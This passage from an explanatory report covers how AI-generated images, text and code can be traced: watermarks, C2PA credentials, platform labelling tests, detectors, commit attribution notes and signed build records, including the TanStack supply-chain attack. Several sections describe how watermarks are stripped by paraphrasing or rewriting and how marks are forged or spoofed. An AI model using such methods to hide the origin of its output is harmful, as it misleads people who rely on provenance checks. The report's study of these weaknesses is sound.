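False matches increase with the size of the collection. If one comparison in a billion produced a false match, a search through 10 billion images would return about ten wrong ones. Storing the fingerprints also costs money, and Gowal and colleagues expect companies to keep them only for a limited time, so a search may find no match for an old image.

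Gowal and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining watermarks with fingerprints, because watermark checks tend to miss generated images, while fingerprint checks tend to match images they shouldn't. The combination can also expose a forgery. If someone copies a Google watermark onto a genuine photograph, the photograph won't match anything in Google's store of generated images.

The recovered credential belongs to the original notice, and the screenshot may differ from it. If someone adds "do not" to the screenshot, the watermark could still lead residents to the water company's genuine credential. The hash would not match any screenshot, edited or not, so a mismatch would not reveal the change. Since the repository is only required to keep the credential, not the image, residents may have no original to compare the screenshot with.

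A tool also needs to find the repository that holds a given credential. C2PA does not run a central repository, and in 2025 its members were still discussing how tools should locate the right one.

### What platforms keep and show

A platform can read a credential, label the post and then delete the credential, so a platform that labels AI content may not preserve the marks in the file.

In an October 2025 test for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a credential and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

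Larger tests have focused on labels. Indicator ran one in 2025 and another in March 2026. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to four platforms, except where a platform did not accept a file (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

| Test | Uploads | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%); the best platform, Pinterest, labelled 55% |
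| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, posted on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to four platforms | 36 (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 |

The rates seem to be rising, most of all on Instagram, although the tests used different files and tools.

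Many of the labels were missing for reasons other than laundering. In the September test, 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable mark when the researchers uploaded them. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, explains what had gone wrong in March. Meta's generator wrote its disclosure in ordinary photo metadata, which Instagram read and LinkedIn did not. LinkedIn read C2PA credentials, which Instagram apparently ignored. Pinterest checked both but could read only OpenAI's credentials and not Google's, because the two companies used different versions of the standard.

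Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where they could. Most of the metadata was gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own tools check for, including SynthID, were still detectable. The test was small, used a single account, and included only three tools that used SynthID out of ten, but what happened on real platforms fits what the laboratory results suggest. TikTok was the only platform that consistently attached a new AI credential to downloaded files.

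Labels were rarer on posts by the public. The researchers searched for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and examined 400 of the results by hand. They found 43 realistic fakes, and 14 of them (33%) had a platform label. Some creators may have removed the marks or used a tool that never added any. The true share of fakes with labels could be lower, because the researchers counted a post as fake only when they saw clear signs and may have missed the most convincing ones.

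### The public SynthID Detector

On 6 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to anyone who signs in. Users can upload an image, video or sound file and check it for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Support for Apple's models is due "soon", according to Romero (2026, *Google's SynthID AI detector will work with Apple's models 'soon'*).

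By May 2026, SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. A year earlier, the total was just over 10 billion items.

As with Claude's text watermark, failing to detect a mark does not show that a person made the file, and detecting one does not show whether AI generated the file or only edited it, or which account was used. A real photograph with one corner retouched with AI can test positive.

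Google concedes that the detector flags unmarked files in very rare cases, but the portal's documentation gives no error rates for images, video or audio. People make about a million SynthID checks a day across Google's products. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, as in the SynthID-O tests, a million checks of unmarked files would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

The portal's terms also forbid automated bulk checks, so a newsroom can't use it to scan everything posted about a flood. For now, a fact-checker who doesn't know which generator made a picture may have to try one company's tool after another. The EU code asks its signatories to provide a shared way to route such queries by 2 February 2027.

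In August, Google began letting users remove the visible mark from its AI images (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). The invisible mark stays, but it helps only people who think to check for it, so ordinary viewers have less evidence that an image is AI-generated.

### Misleading marks on intact files

A mark can also survive and still mislead people. In 2024, Meta began tagging images on Facebook and Instagram as the work of AI. Photographers complained that the tag appeared on their own pictures after they edited them in Photoshop, which attaches content credentials automatically. Meta then changed the wording to "AI Info", according to The Verge. The credentials recorded how someone had edited a photograph and may have been accurate, but Meta used them to describe the whole picture.

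Nemecek and colleagues demonstrated the reverse error, in which AI images pass as ordinary edited photographs. They generated 500 images, watermarked them and attached signed credentials that described an edit in photo software but omitted their AI origin. The signatures were valid because the C2PA standard does not require signers to disclose that AI made an image, so software that checked only the credentials would have found nothing wrong.

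But the researchers had issued their own certificate, so a checker that consulted C2PA's trust list should have reported an unknown signer. Checking the list would not solve the whole problem, because if someone opens an AI image that has already lost its credential, even a trusted editing program that keeps accurate records can certify only the changes made in that program. C2PA accepts that histories can have gaps and says people can then rely on the most recent signer.

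The proposed remedy is to read the credential and the watermark together and flag any contradiction. This check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including the compressed, cropped and "screenshot" versions. But all the images came from the same 500 AI pictures, including those classed as authentic, which had a valid credential and no watermark. The experiment therefore shows that software can reliably compare two marks, but not how well this would separate real photographs from generated ones.

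When the marks on a file contradict each other, the contradiction alone does not show which one is misleading. A photographer may have used an AI tool to remove a lamp post and signed an honest account of the edit, or a forger may have added an AI watermark to a genuine picture. To find out, an investigator would need the photographer's original file or the AI provider's record of what its model produced.

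## Is there a limit on how robust any watermark can be?

Yes. No watermark can survive every rewrite that leaves the content as good as before, provided two assumptions hold, and they largely do for ordinary prose. Cryptographers can still prove that some watermarks survive limited editing, and since 2024 they have extended these proofs to more kinds of editing.

### The limit for detectors in general

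Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that how well any detector can work, with or without a watermark, is limited by how much AI text and human text differ.

The measure of difference is the total variation distance (TV), the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. Suppose 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts contain a semicolon, and no other test separates the two groups better. TV is then 0.2. It would be 0 if AI and human writing were identical, and 1 if they had no text in common.

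The measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The theorem puts a ceiling on it:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging the highest true positive rate this limit allows over all false positive rates gives the formula.

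If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. With a TV of 0.9 the limit is 0.995, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still find at most 91% of AI texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI-generated text will shrink as models improve, but their evidence is thin. They compared GPT-2 models of several sizes after sorting the whole vocabulary into five groups. Grouping words can only hide differences, so the true TV may be much larger than their estimates and need not fall when the estimates do.

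*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) points out in reply that a detector may also have more than one text to examine. If an account has published 100 posts, about 60 would contain a semicolon if AI wrote them and about 40 if a person did. A cut-off at 50 would misjudge only about 2% of accounts, although the same test is nearly useless on one post. The TV between two collections of texts approaches 1 exponentially as the collections grow. The number of texts needed rises with 1/TV², so halving the TV between single texts quadruples the number needed. Longer texts help in the same way.

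The simplest version of this result assumes that the texts are independent and all come from one kind of writer. The best possible detector would also need to know how probable each text is in human writing, and nobody knows that. A resident with one short boil-water notice has neither a long text nor several texts to test.

A detector with the secret key can compare texts by their number of green tokens. In the earlier example of a 200-token text, a person would write about 100 green tokens and the marked model 140. The TV between the distributions of those counts is above 0.99, however human the model's prose sounds, because people who don't know the key can't favour its green tokens. When paraphrasing cut the model's green count to 110, the TV fell to about 0.52, which caps the AUROC at 0.88 for any detector that relies on the count.

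### Why no watermark survives every rewrite

Could a better design keep that difference large after any rewrite? Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark "strong" if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content significantly worse. A "weak" watermark only has to resist specified changes, such as a limited number of edits. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker can do two things:

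1. Judge whether a new version answers the original request as well as the old one did.
2. Make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, where a series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

After enough changes, the text no longer depends on the original, much as the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards doesn't depend on the order before shuffling. It therefore doesn't depend on the watermark key either. A detector with a low false positive rate rarely flags text that is independent of the key, so it probably won't flag the changed text. This argument applies to any watermark, even if the detector is secret.

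If the false positive rate is ε, the simplest version of the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − ε)/2, or 49.5% when ε is 1%. The rate is halved because this version covers only starting texts of at least median quality. A fuller version, which also makes assumptions about lower-quality texts, brings the rate close to 99%.

The attacker has to preserve the output's quality but not its meaning. A student needs an essay that would earn the same grade, and a hoaxer needs an equally convincing hoax. The theorem therefore still applies to schemes that mark the meaning of sentences, as SAMark does. When a request has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, the attacker has nothing to change, but the model can't embed a watermark either.

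### How well the assumptions hold now

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues had to combine several models to meet the two assumptions. A small model altered news text from a larger, marked one, while other models judged the quality. The average green-list score fell from 6.2 standard deviations to 1.6, and GPT-4 rated the results almost as good as the originals. Unmarked text would average 0, so the altered text was still somewhat connected to the original. The experiment shows that a detector could fail to detect the mark in practice, but it doesn't test whether small changes can reach every good answer. Nobody has shown that they can for real prose, or how many changes it would take.

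The first assumption is easier to meet now that capable rewriting models are widely available. The same model can both judge and rewrite notices, essays and posts. It can also write them from scratch, with no mark to remove. The theorem therefore matters most when the marked model can do something that unmarked models can't, which is unlikely for a task as simple as writing a boil-water notice.

Judging an answer is harder when it has to be correct. Zhang and colleagues rely on the rule of thumb that checking is easier than writing, which they acknowledge they have not proved. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) disputes it for program code, where checking means observing what a program does when it runs, and being confident that you would notice an error is not enough.

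The objection to the proof is a good one, but it doesn't make code watermarks safe. Some changes, such as renaming a variable throughout a program, preserve the program's behaviour by design, so nobody has to judge the result.

### What a watermark can provably survive

The theorem doesn't apply to weak watermarks, because they are guaranteed to survive only limited changes. Cryptographers have also tried to make these watermarks undetectable, meaning that without the key, no efficient test can distinguish marked output from ordinary output, even after many queries.

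Watermarking schemes that seed each choice with the preceding text can't easily be both robust and undetectable. If each bit of the text depends on the previous ℓ bits, the mark survives only when errors are much rarer than one in ℓ. A smaller ℓ makes the mark more robust, but seeds begin to repeat after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) outputs, which exposes a pattern. With ℓ = 40, this happens after about a million outputs.

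Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, avoided this trade-off. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can read it despite errors. Redundancy usually creates visible patterns, but the output of a *pseudorandom code* looks random to anyone without the key. The watermark works like this:

1. For each answer, the software generates a fresh string of bits. The key lists many small groups of positions in the string, and the number of 1s in a group is even more often than chance would produce.
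2. The model uses these bits in place of ordinary random numbers when it chooses tokens, so the text tends to match them.
3. The detector turns the text back into bits and counts the groups with an even number of 1s. In unrelated text, about half of the groups pass.

If a share p of the recovered bits is wrong and each group has t positions, the share of groups that pass is about

1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2

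With groups of 10 bits and 10% of bits wrong, 55.4% of groups pass. If the groups behave independently, about 1,400 of them would put that rate four standard deviations above chance. With 25% of bits wrong, only 50.05% pass, and for the same result the detector would need about 17 million groups and a text with at least that many bits. Smaller groups would keep more of the signal, but they are easier for an attacker to find by trial and error.

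Christ and Gunn proved that the mark survives random changes to any fixed share of the bits below one half. In text with few repeated words, it also survives random deletion of any fixed share below 100%. Both results require a long enough text with enough real choice between words, and they assume that certain problems about noisy equations are hard to solve. The mark also survives cropping if enough of the text remains.

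The limit of one half is more generous than it may seem. If each token stands for one random bit, a random replacement changes that bit only half the time, so replacing every token this way would change about half of the bits.

It is also the highest limit possible for watermarks built on such codes. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves this without assuming that an attacker can judge quality. For a code with q possible symbols, the limit is 1 − 1/q, which is a half for bits and three quarters for four symbols. Beyond that limit, an attacker can make the string completely random, and a detector that still flagged it would also flag unrelated random strings.

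This limit applies to the hidden bits, and an edit that changes half of them may barely change the picture. When Francati and colleagues cropped and resized images with a pseudorandom-code watermark, about half of the bits flipped and the detector no longer found the watermark, although the images looked intact. Meta's Pixel Seal survived a 10% crop and resizing in every test described earlier, so robustness depends heavily on how a design turns pixels into bits.

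Real editors choose which words to change rather than making random errors, and one inserted word shifts everything after it, so the detector checks the wrong positions. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) presents the first undetectable text watermark that withstands a fixed share of deliberately chosen insertions, deletions and substitutions in realistic text. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has the detection key and unlimited computing power. In principle, a provider could publish such a detector without making the watermark easier to remove.

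That is a real advance, but the amount of editing the guarantee covers may be small. This amount scales roughly with the seventh power of the entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next token is, so halving the entropy divides it by about 128. The proof that the mark is undetectable also depends on a new conjecture that cryptographers have had little time to test.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, kept to the older assumptions of Christ and Gunn. Their code lets anyone embed a mark without giving them the ability to detect it, but the number of edits it tolerates grows more slowly than the text. If that number grew with the square root of the text's length, for instance, the code would tolerate 100 edits in 10,000 bits but only 1,000 in a million, a fall from 1% to 0.1%. None of the existing codes they compare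 combines public embedding, ordinary bits and tolerance of edits to a fixed share of the text.

### Robustness and forgery

Robustness makes piggyback spoofing possible, because a mark that survives light editing also survives a change from "boil your water" to "drink your water".

An attacker can also compose new text that carries the mark. The usual guarantee against false positives holds only for writers who have never seen marked output. Sadasivan and colleagues inferred green lists for 181 common words from a model's output and used them to compose human-written forgeries. The detector's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, meaning the forgeries nearly always scored higher than text the model had written.

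*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a detector should flag an attacker's text if and only if it is close to something the attacker obtained from the marked model. The watermark must therefore be both robust to small changes and hard to forge. An ordinary digital signature isn't robust in this sense, because any change to the text invalidates it.

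By this standard, "drink your water" isn't a forgery, because it is one word away from genuine output. No distance threshold would solve the problem, since changing one word can reverse a message and changing a hundred can leave it intact. Lin and colleagues therefore add *recoverability*, which means that the detector also returns the original passage so that a reader can compare the two versions. Their scheme is the first undetectable one with all these properties, but it handles only substitutions, so its guarantees would cover replacing "boil" with "drink" but not inserting "do not".

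Their standard ties a text to a key, which could belong to a model's owner or to one user. If a provider gave each account its own key, a surviving mark could identify the account as well as the model, but a thorough enough rewrite would still break the link between the text and the key.

Another solution is to use two tests. Christ and Gunn's watermark can have a secret detector that tolerates editing and a public one that identifies only passages the model wrote and that nobody can feasibly fool with a forgery. Cocktail similarly combines a robust signal with a fragile one. But fitting a signature into text has proved difficult in practice. Feng and colleagues report that the signature in an earlier scheme, Bileve, can fail on unedited text because software may split the same words into different tokens when it reads them back.

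### The cost of removal

The theorems rule out a mark that survives every determined rewrite, at least for content with many equally good versions. They still allow marks that survive compression, cropping or a copy editor's changes. Zhang and colleagues think such marks could keep AI text out of training data and make cheating or misinformation less convenient.

Inconvenience is only useful if removing the watermark takes real effort, and none of these proofs sets a minimum for that effort. Text watermarks can take very little effort to remove. Sadasivan and colleagues cut detection of a green-list watermark from 99.8% to below 20% with five rounds of paraphrasing, which together took about 36 seconds per 300-token passage.

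Francati and colleagues suggest that making watermarks much more robust will require putting them in the meaning or structure of content. So far, this has taken a lot of computation, because the provider has to generate and discard many drafts, while someone paraphrasing the result needs to generate only one.

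## Can code be traced to the system that produced it?

Code can often be traced to the process that packaged it, but much less reliably to the AI that wrote it. Code leaves less room for a watermark than prose does, and software that tries to recognise AI-written code by its style does badly on unfamiliar material. Many coding tools add a note naming the AI, but users can switch it off. Signed build records are much harder to fake, although in May 2026 attackers published malicious software that carried genuine ones.

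### Why code has little room for a watermark

Like factual prose, code is full of points where only one token fits, as after "2 + 2 =" in Anthropic's example. This Python function adds up a list of prices:

```
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        result += price
    return result
```

The code has 19 words and symbols, but whoever wrote it chose little more than the four names "total", "prices", "result" and "price". Python's grammar and the task determine nearly everything else, and each name has to stay the same when it is used again.

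If about one token in five offers a real choice, detecting a green-list watermark takes a much longer text. In the earlier example, 70% of tokens were green and the score reached the threshold of 4 after 100 tokens. If 70% of the tokens that offer a choice are green, and half of the others are, the overall green share is 54%. The score after T tokens is then 0.08 × √T, which reaches 4 at 2,500 tokens.

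A scheme called SWEET marks and counts only the tokens where the model was uncertain. By the same arithmetic, it needs 100 such tokens, which takes about 500 tokens of code. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that SWEET's fixed cut-off for uncertainty may not suit both simple and complex code.

Pushing the model harder towards marked tokens can break the program. Xu, Liu and Yin (2026), in *SynMark*, had CodeLlama solve a standard set of programming problems. It solved 22% without a watermark and 2–9% with each of four earlier watermarks. Their scheme, which interferes less with keywords and operators, kept the rate at 20%. Claude's watermark avoids this damage, but there is also less of it to detect in code.

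### Do code watermarks survive renaming and rewriting?

Names are among the few places where a code watermark can go, and programmers change them all the time. In 2024, Suresh, Ugare and colleagues published the first in-depth robustness study, *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* They found that simple changes that did not affect the program's behaviour often cut the true positive rate below 50%. A year later, *Disappearing Ink* reported that obfuscation reduced three watermarking schemes to an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

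Newer schemes do better against mild changes. SynMark hides eight bits in the code and ties them to the role of each passage in the program rather than to the exact preceding tokens. Xu and colleagues measured the share of bits that a detector read correctly, where guessing would give 50%. These are their results for one model, OpenCoder:

| Change to the code | SynMark | Four earlier schemes |
|---|---|---|
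| None | 80% | 69–78% |
| Renaming | 78% | 58–71% |
| Added comments | 80% | 64–76% |
| Restructured loops, conditions and similar | 64% | 52–61% |

If errors were independent, reading 80% of the bits correctly would mean getting all eight right only about 17% of the time. That would fall to about 3% after restructuring. Eight bits can distinguish only 256 accounts. The test used the same kinds of change that SynMark was trained on and left out complete rewrites by another AI model.

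Zhang and colleagues tested such rewrites. In their scheme, RoCoMark, a model first writes working code, and a separate program then swaps some names and constructions for equivalent ones to encode four bits. Over 99.7% of working programs still passed their tests after marking. Renaming half of the variables did limited damage to detection, leaving an AUROC of about 0.90. But after another AI model had rewritten the code, the detector found the mark in 46% of programs, compared with 41% and 36% for two earlier watermarks.

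The detector also wrongly flagged 4.6% of unmarked programs. A rate near this is expected, since four random bits match a given pattern once in 16 tries. If 100 of 1,000 programs carried the mark and someone had rewritten them all, the detector would flag about 46 marked programs and 42 unmarked ones. A longer message would reduce these false matches but require more free choices in the code.

All these tests kept each program in its original programming language. Translating a program from Python into Java, for example, would probably make it harder to trace, because translation replaces the syntax and may also change the names.

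### Can software recognise AI-written code by its style?

A classifier needs no cooperation from the company that made the model. It learns from examples of human and AI code, so its success depends on how closely new code resembles those examples.

In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) trained a range of classifiers on Python, Java and C++ solutions to algorithm problems. They report macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 for how well a classifier recognises both human and AI code. Random guessing scored 0.46 across the whole test.

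| Code in the test | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Same kind of code, same languages | 0.63 |
| Same kind of code, other languages | 0.42 |
| Research code and general software, same languages | 0.20 |
| Research code and general software, other languages | 0.21 |

The classifiers did worse when the code's purpose changed than when its language changed. Researchers often explain their code at length in comments, while solutions to algorithm problems tend to be terse. The classifiers had apparently learned some of these habits instead of what distinguishes AI code. Whenever every classifier got the same sample wrong, the sample was human code labeled as AI code. A student accused of cheating because of such a classifier would have good reason to object.

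Better training helps classifiers distinguish AI code from human code, but that doesn't identify which AI system wrote it. In a competition, the system described in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) reached an F1 of 0.79 on unfamiliar languages and kinds of code, compared with 0.31 for the baseline. When Orel and colleagues tested whether classifiers could identify which family of models had written a sample, the best scored 0.33. It recognised 81% of samples from OpenAI's models, of which there were only two, but 18% of those from Google's Gemini. For models missing from the training data, the classifiers' average score was 0.05.

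Much real code is also written partly by people and partly by AI. *Droid* (2025), an earlier collection on which AICD Bench builds, found that most detectors struggled with code that an AI had only refined and were almost useless against code from models trained to write like people.

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this question in real projects in *Agent or Human?*. Developers save their work as "commits", each a set of changes with a short message. The researchers collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. They hid every note that named an AI agent and trained detectors on what was left.

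The best detector had an AUROC of 0.86, but only about a third of its flags would be right, because only 5.9% of the commits in the test came from known agents. In 10,000 commits, it would correctly flag about 290 of the 590 agent commits and wrongly flag about 590 others. Some of the flags counted as wrong may be right, because the researchers had to count a commit as human if it had no recognised sign of AI.

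Most of the evidence was in the commit message. A typical message from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had 73 words, while people in the same projects typically wrote 10. The AUROC was 0.72 with the changed code alone, and among commits of similar size it fell to 0.53 for Claude Code, which is close to chance. A project that asks for short messages would therefore unintentionally remove most of the evidence.

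Detectors also become less accurate over time. For GitHub's Copilot, the AUROC of a detector trained on earlier months fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of Copilot's commits carried a standard template. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help reviewers decide which commits to review first, but cannot replace a record made at the time.

### Notes that name an AI assistant

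Such a record can be a single line in a commit message. By default, Claude Code adds one that reads "Co-Authored-By: Claude" and includes the model's identifier. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted 7.8 million commits with this line over 13 months, from about 185,500 authors.

The tool writes the note, but users can change it or turn it off. According to Horikawa and colleagues, Claude Code users can replace the note with any text, and users and administrators of Cursor, an AI code editor, can disable it. In three consecutive releases, Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot in its editor, Visual Studio Code. A fall in the number of notes may therefore reflect a new setting rather than less use of AI.

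Agents also leave traces in different places. For *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched GitHub in October 2025 for signs of OpenAI's Codex. They found about 2.1 million matches in the names of branches (separate lines of work within a project) and 2.3 million in labels, but found Codex's email address in only about 300 commits. GitHub keeps labels separately from the code, so a copy of the code doesn't include them. Older tools that complete a line as someone types leave no trace in the project.

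When a note is present, it is usually reliable. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) inspected 500 commits that its search had attributed to agents and judged all 500 attributions correct. But inspecting a commit can't show how much of it the agent wrote, or whether someone typed the note by hand.

Missing notes are the larger problem. In a project to produce a computer-checked mathematical proof, AI sessions generated all of the formal code and all 2,778 commits. An audit in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) found that only 788 commits (28.4%) named an agent. Git, which stores the commits, recorded the rest under human accounts. Early on, agents working on people's computers committed under those people's accounts, so this could happen without anyone hiding anything.

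If commits don't record AI use, a dispute over whether AI wrote the code may be impossible to resolve. Horikawa and colleagues describe a contribution to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, while the contributor said AI had only completed lines. The commits had no agent signature, and the available evidence wasn't enough to determine who was right.

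### Attribution line by line

A note on a commit applies to all of its changes, even if an agent wrote two lines and a person wrote two hundred. Agent Trace, an open format that Cursor published as a draft in early 2026, labels ranges of lines within each file instead. The coding tool writes a separate record that marks each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The record can also include the model's name and a link to the conversation in which it wrote the code.

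That link is important because it leads from the code to a session, but people can follow it only if the provider or the user has kept the conversation. The record is also limited to what the tool can detect. If a developer pastes in code from a chatbot in another window, the editor may be unable to identify its source.

Ordinary handling of code affects each of these records differently. Developers often "squash" several commits into one before adding it to a project's main version. They also copy code between projects and occasionally retype it.

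| Record | Who creates it | After squashing | After copying or retyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The provider, or a program that processes the finished code | Unchanged, if the code is unchanged | Survives an exact copy, even a retyped one, but weakens if names or structure change |
| Commit note | The coding tool, under the user's settings, or the user | Lost unless the new message includes it; if kept, it covers all the combined changes | Lost |
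| Agent Trace record | The coding tool | May point to a commit that is no longer in the main history | Lost unless someone copies the record too, or matches the lines by their hash |

A watermark has a clear advantage only when someone retypes the code. Xu and colleagues make a similar case for watermarking, arguing that logs and platform data don't stay with code when people reuse it.

### Disclosure rules and the Linux kernel

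Some open-source projects ask contributors to declare their use of AI. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a project called picoclaw that requires contributors to say whether their work is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. The project behind Terraform, a widely used tool for managing computer infrastructure, directly asks AI agents to identify themselves in the title of a contribution. It's unclear how many contributors, or agents, comply.

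*AI Coding Assistants*, part of the documentation for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), originally asked for an "Assisted-by" line disclosing the AI tool and model version. On 1 July 2026, the developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening this to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), arguing that naming products gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated the proposal as *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the lines before accepting patches.

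Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to abolish the requirement. He wrote that not everyone followed it and that it wasn't clear why the project was collecting the information. Corbet replied that many people didn't follow the requirement because they didn't know it existed.

The shorter line was in force by September. In October, the maintainers decided to remove the requirement, according to a report by the news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). They still wanted contributors to say how they had made their patches, but in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. That email normally stays in the mailing list's archive and does not become part of the code's history. By November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer had a section on attribution.

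The kernel project still allows only a human to add the "Signed-off-by" line that every contribution needs. That person takes full responsibility for the contribution, including for reviewing any AI-generated code, so there is always someone to hold responsible, whichever tool the contributor used. LPAR, a blog critical of the change, objects that if serious defects appear later, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI introduced them. This is a fair point, but the old tags wouldn't have settled the matter either, because so many people left them out.

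### How a build record works

Most people never see source code. They install a package that a build process has made from it. A build record is a signed statement of how this happened, and three open projects supply its main parts. In-toto defines a general format for signed statements about software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a statement about a build should contain and how far to trust it. Sigstore handles the signatures. A typical build works like this:

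1. A build service fetches the source code from a named repository, at one exact commit, and turns it into a package.
2. The service calculates the package's digest, a hash of the finished file.
3. It writes a statement that links this digest to the source, the build service and the instructions it followed.
4. Sigstore checks the identity of the build job and issues a short-lived certificate for signing the statement. A public log keeps a copy of the signature.
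5. Before installing the package, a verifier recalculates the digest, checks the signature and compares the source and the build service with the ones it expects.

The digest makes the record as sensitive to change as a content credential. Under SHA-256, a common method for calculating digests, the digest of a file containing only "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the "h" changes a single byte, but the digest then begins 185f8db3, so the old record no longer matches. Someone who edits the source and rebuilds it needs a new record from their own build.

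A build record this fragile is still useful if the verifier rejects every package without a valid one. Removing the record then makes the package impossible to install, so an attacker gains nothing by removing it and has to forge a record or obtain a real one.

This depends on the verifier requiring a record. If it accepts packages without one, an attacker can leave it out. The verifier also has to check that the record shows the expected source. Otherwise, an attacker could build a malicious package from their own repository and attach a valid record of having done so.

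### Genuine records on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of open-source tools for building websites. *Shai-Hulud compromises the @tanstack ecosystem* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that one affected package normally has more than 12 million downloads a week. The malicious versions were on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and carried valid build records.

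The attackers had run their own code inside TanStack's legitimate release process, which then produced the records as usual. According to SLSA, the records correctly identified the build service as a machine hosted by GitHub, the source repository as TanStack's and the release instructions as the project's own. They were indistinguishable from the records on TanStack's genuine packages, so a verifier that compared them with the expected values would have accepted them.

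The records could not establish whether the code that ran was the code TanStack had meant to run. In SLSA's summary, "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended." A stricter check of the records alone would not have helped, because nothing in them was false.

Some early reports said the TanStack packages met SLSA's Build Level 3, which SLSA disputes. npm's built-in records reach Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 2 still gives useful protection, because an impostor with a similarly named package can't produce a record pointing to the real project's repository. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build from outside interference, and SLSA says the service that built the TanStack packages did not do this. A service that met this requirement would have prevented the attack.

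SLSA doesn't claim that Level 3 would make a package safe. At Level 2, users have to trust each developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 they rely more on the build platform, which could also fail. Even a perfectly isolated build will package malicious source code if a maintainer has approved it.

The clearest warning sign, which was outside the build records, was that both runs that published malicious packages had ended with the status "failure". A failed run should not normally publish anything. Standard verification tools don't check a run's status, but SLSA estimates that an alert for failed runs that publish packages would have exposed the problem within minutes. Monitoring the process as it ran could therefore have revealed a problem that checking the finished packages could not.

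Another check is independent rebuilding, in which a second organisation builds the same source on its own machines and compares the result. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives exactly the same file, the two digests should match unless the package was altered during the original build. This check doesn't detect malicious code in the source itself, because both builds would contain it.

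### From the package back to the AI

The TanStack malware also left false evidence of authorship. Kennedy reports that as it spread, it added commits to other projects under an identity that imitated Claude Code. An investigator who trusted the author name would have wrongly blamed Claude Code for those commits. Git lets people enter almost any author name, so the name is unreliable evidence without a verified signature.

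A build record doesn't normally fill this gap, because it describes how source code became a package, not how the source was written. SLSA's newer Source Track covers changes to the source, and can record which accounts took part and whether the project's review rules were in force. But a developer who pastes in Claude's code and commits it under their own account would look the same in those records as one who wrote every line.

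Suppose the water company's app sends a boil-water notice to the wrong town because of one faulty line of code. A sound build record can identify the exact commit the installed app was built from. Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents and its message, so if someone later deleted a "Co-Authored-By" note, the commit's identifier would no longer match the one in the build record. If the note is there, an investigator has good reason to suspect a particular model, and an Agent Trace record might lead to the conversation as well. If the tool never added a note, the investigator can trace the line only to a developer's account, and must rely on that developer's memory or on logs kept elsewhere to find out whether an AI wrote it.

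## Do labels survive when agents and tools pass information on?

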